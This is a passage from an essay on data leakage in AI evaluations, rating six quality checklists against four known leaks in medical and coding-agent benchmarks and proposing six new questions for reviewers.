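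AI researchers have also written checklists for benchmarks. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, surveyed the known flaws of language benchmarks and concluded that most proposed solutions address only a few of them. They wrote one checklist for people who build benchmarks and another for people who use them, and tried both on three well-known benchmarks. Their survey covers training contamination and cues that let a model guess the answer, but only in fixed benchmarks with text as input and output, so it excludes software agents that search a repository.

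BetterBench, a broader assessment framework from 2024, includes a checklist for minimum quality. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist of 2025 is more relevant to the problem of published fixes, because it was written for tests of agents and covers keeping the agent away from the correct answers.

### Would they have caught four known leaks?

The table applies six of these checklists to four leaks: billing codes used to predict death, discharge summaries used as patient cases, the test patient's own case report in a diagnostic program's catalog, and published fixes in a repository's history.

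The ratings are the author's judgments, based on the wording of the items regardless of the field each list was written for. "Catches" means an item plainly covers the leak, and "could" means it does so only if the reviewer reads it broadly. The numbers refer to items.

| Checklist | Billing codes | Discharge summaries | Case reports in a catalog | Fixes in the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUADAS (2003) | Catches (12) | Could (10, 12) | Could (12) | Could (10, 12) |
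| QUADAS-2 (2011) | Could (blinding) | Could (blinding) | Misses | Could (blinding) |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Catches (2.4) | Catches (2.3) | Could (2.4) | Could (2.4) |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Could (9b) | Could (9b) | Misses | Misses |
| Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy (2023) | Catches (illegitimate input) | Could (illegitimate input) | Could (illegitimate input) | Could (illegitimate input) |
| CLEAR-RD (2026) | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

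QUADAS-3 isn't in the table because its results depend so much on how the reviewers describe the ideal trial. A careful description could expose all four leaks. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist would catch the published fixes if the benchmark's builders realize that the history contains them.

The discharge summaries are the hardest to rate. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI will catch the leak if they treat the whole text as the input and know who wrote it. A benchmark builder might reply that the text describes only the patient's condition before admission, and that a doctor could have obtained the same facts at the time. That would be a reasonable basis for answering "yes" to question 2.4, but it doesn't answer 2.3, because the writer knew the diagnosis when choosing which symptoms to mention.

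None of the six clearly covers the catalog. Most checklists divide a study into inputs, outcomes and training data, and a library that the system consults during the test is none of these. A reviewer could treat the catalog as an input under 2.4, but would probably do so only after hearing about the problem elsewhere.

The same applies to most of the "could" ratings. Reviewers read a question broadly when they already suspect something, so these ratings are closer to "misses" for a reviewer who has never heard of the leak. CLEAR-RD misses all four cases because none has a fixed rule that calculates the answer from the model's inputs. It would catch the autism labels, which it was designed to do.

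### Do reviewers use checklists, and do they agree?

In medicine, many reviewers of AI studies use no checklist. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 reviews published up to 2020. Only 36 assessed the quality of the studies they covered, and 27 used *QUADAS-2*. One team used only the questions it considered applicable.

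The reviewers who did use it worried most about how studies had selected patients. They rated 57.5% of 423 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, compared with 28.6% for the reference standard. In six reviews of AI systems that read scans such as CT and MRI, reviewers rated 81% of the 115 studies as low risk for the reference standard.

That 81% may be too high. Most of the dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed took their labels from the same image the model received as input. If this is nearly as common in studies of other scans, the reviewers must have accepted many such labels. *QUADAS-2* makes that easy, because a study passes the blinding question if the expert labels the scan without seeing the model's output. To object, a reviewer would have to use the question about whether the reference standard is likely to be correct.

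Reviewers often can't answer the relevant questions because papers leave out the necessary facts. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* applied the older PROBAST to 152 newly developed cancer models. One PROBAST question is whether people assessed the inputs without knowing the outcome. The reviewers answered "yes" for 73 models and "no" for one. The papers gave no information for the other 78, so the checklist didn't show whether any of those had a leak.

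*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, used the older version of PROBAST partly because many studies hadn't reported their safeguards against leakage. According to the review, the new version's results would probably have been "dominated by underreporting". That is a fair reason to use the older version if a reviewer wants to compare results with earlier reviews. But missing information about leakage is worth reporting, because readers can't rule out a leak in those studies.

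Kane cites three evaluations of the original QUADAS that found high agreement between reviewers, but Whiting and colleagues reported trouble with several items, including the one on whether patients were representative. Agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since two people can overlook the same leak.

*Piloting QUADAS-3*, by Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues, describes how the developers tested the newest version. The steering group tried it on five papers, 16 people tried it at a workshop, seven researchers thought aloud while using it, and seven authors used it in five reviews. Most liked it, and their comments led to clearer wording. This is good evidence that people can use the tool, but testing whether it detects biased studies would require a set of papers with known flaws.

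Some reviewers now get help from AI. In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, ChatGPT looked for relevant information in the studies and made preliminary judgments for PROBAST+AI. Two people then independently reviewed every judgment. If both read ChatGPT's judgments first, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had assessed the studies without them.

There is less evidence that checklists improve the studies themselves. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that the length of STARD-AI may discourage authors, and that its effect depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. Following a checklist also doesn't guarantee a sound design. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* says it follows the core principles of STARD-AI,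 and reports testing 25 patients with each of two cancers. Equal groups don't reflect the mix of patients in a clinic, and a reviewer using *QUADAS-2* would probably mark the study down for this.

Even specific written warnings can fail. Many of the studies that Ramadan and colleagues reviewed used billing codes from the same hospital stay despite the MIMIC databases' warning. An editor who required an answer to PROBAST+AI's question 2.4 before publishing a study might have more influence than more written advice.

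### Six questions to fill the gaps

The following proposed questions are for papers that report an AI evaluation. They cover points that the existing checklists omit or include only if read broadly.

1. **Who wrote or selected the model's input, and did they know the answer?** For a discharge summary, the honest reply is that the writer did. The paper should then give a score on a version limited to earlier notes.
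2. **Did anyone use the same material to produce the answer key?** This covers labels calculated from the inputs, and experts who labeled the image that the model received.
3. **What could the system consult during the test?** The reply should list catalogs, websites, earlier and later versions of files, and installed software.
4. **Could any of those sources contain this item, its answer or evidence taken from it?** The last part matters for medical catalogs, which may contain a patient's symptoms but not the original report.
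5. **Would the same kind of information be available for a new item when the model has to answer?** A billing code from an earlier stay may pass, while a code from the current stay does not.
6. **What did the model score on the same items without the suspect information?** If nobody has measured this, the paper should say so next to the main score.

An answer of "We don't know" to any of the first five questions should count against a study. Otherwise, researchers who never checked for a leak would get the same rating as those who checked and found nothing. The sixth question needs a more lenient standard, because some leaks are hard to remove and an evaluator may have good reasons to use an old benchmark.

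These questions would also need testing. Two reviewers could apply them to the original papers for a dozen benchmarks, some with leaks that researchers discovered later and some that have survived close scrutiny. The reviewers would have to work separately, without knowing which benchmarks had leaks.
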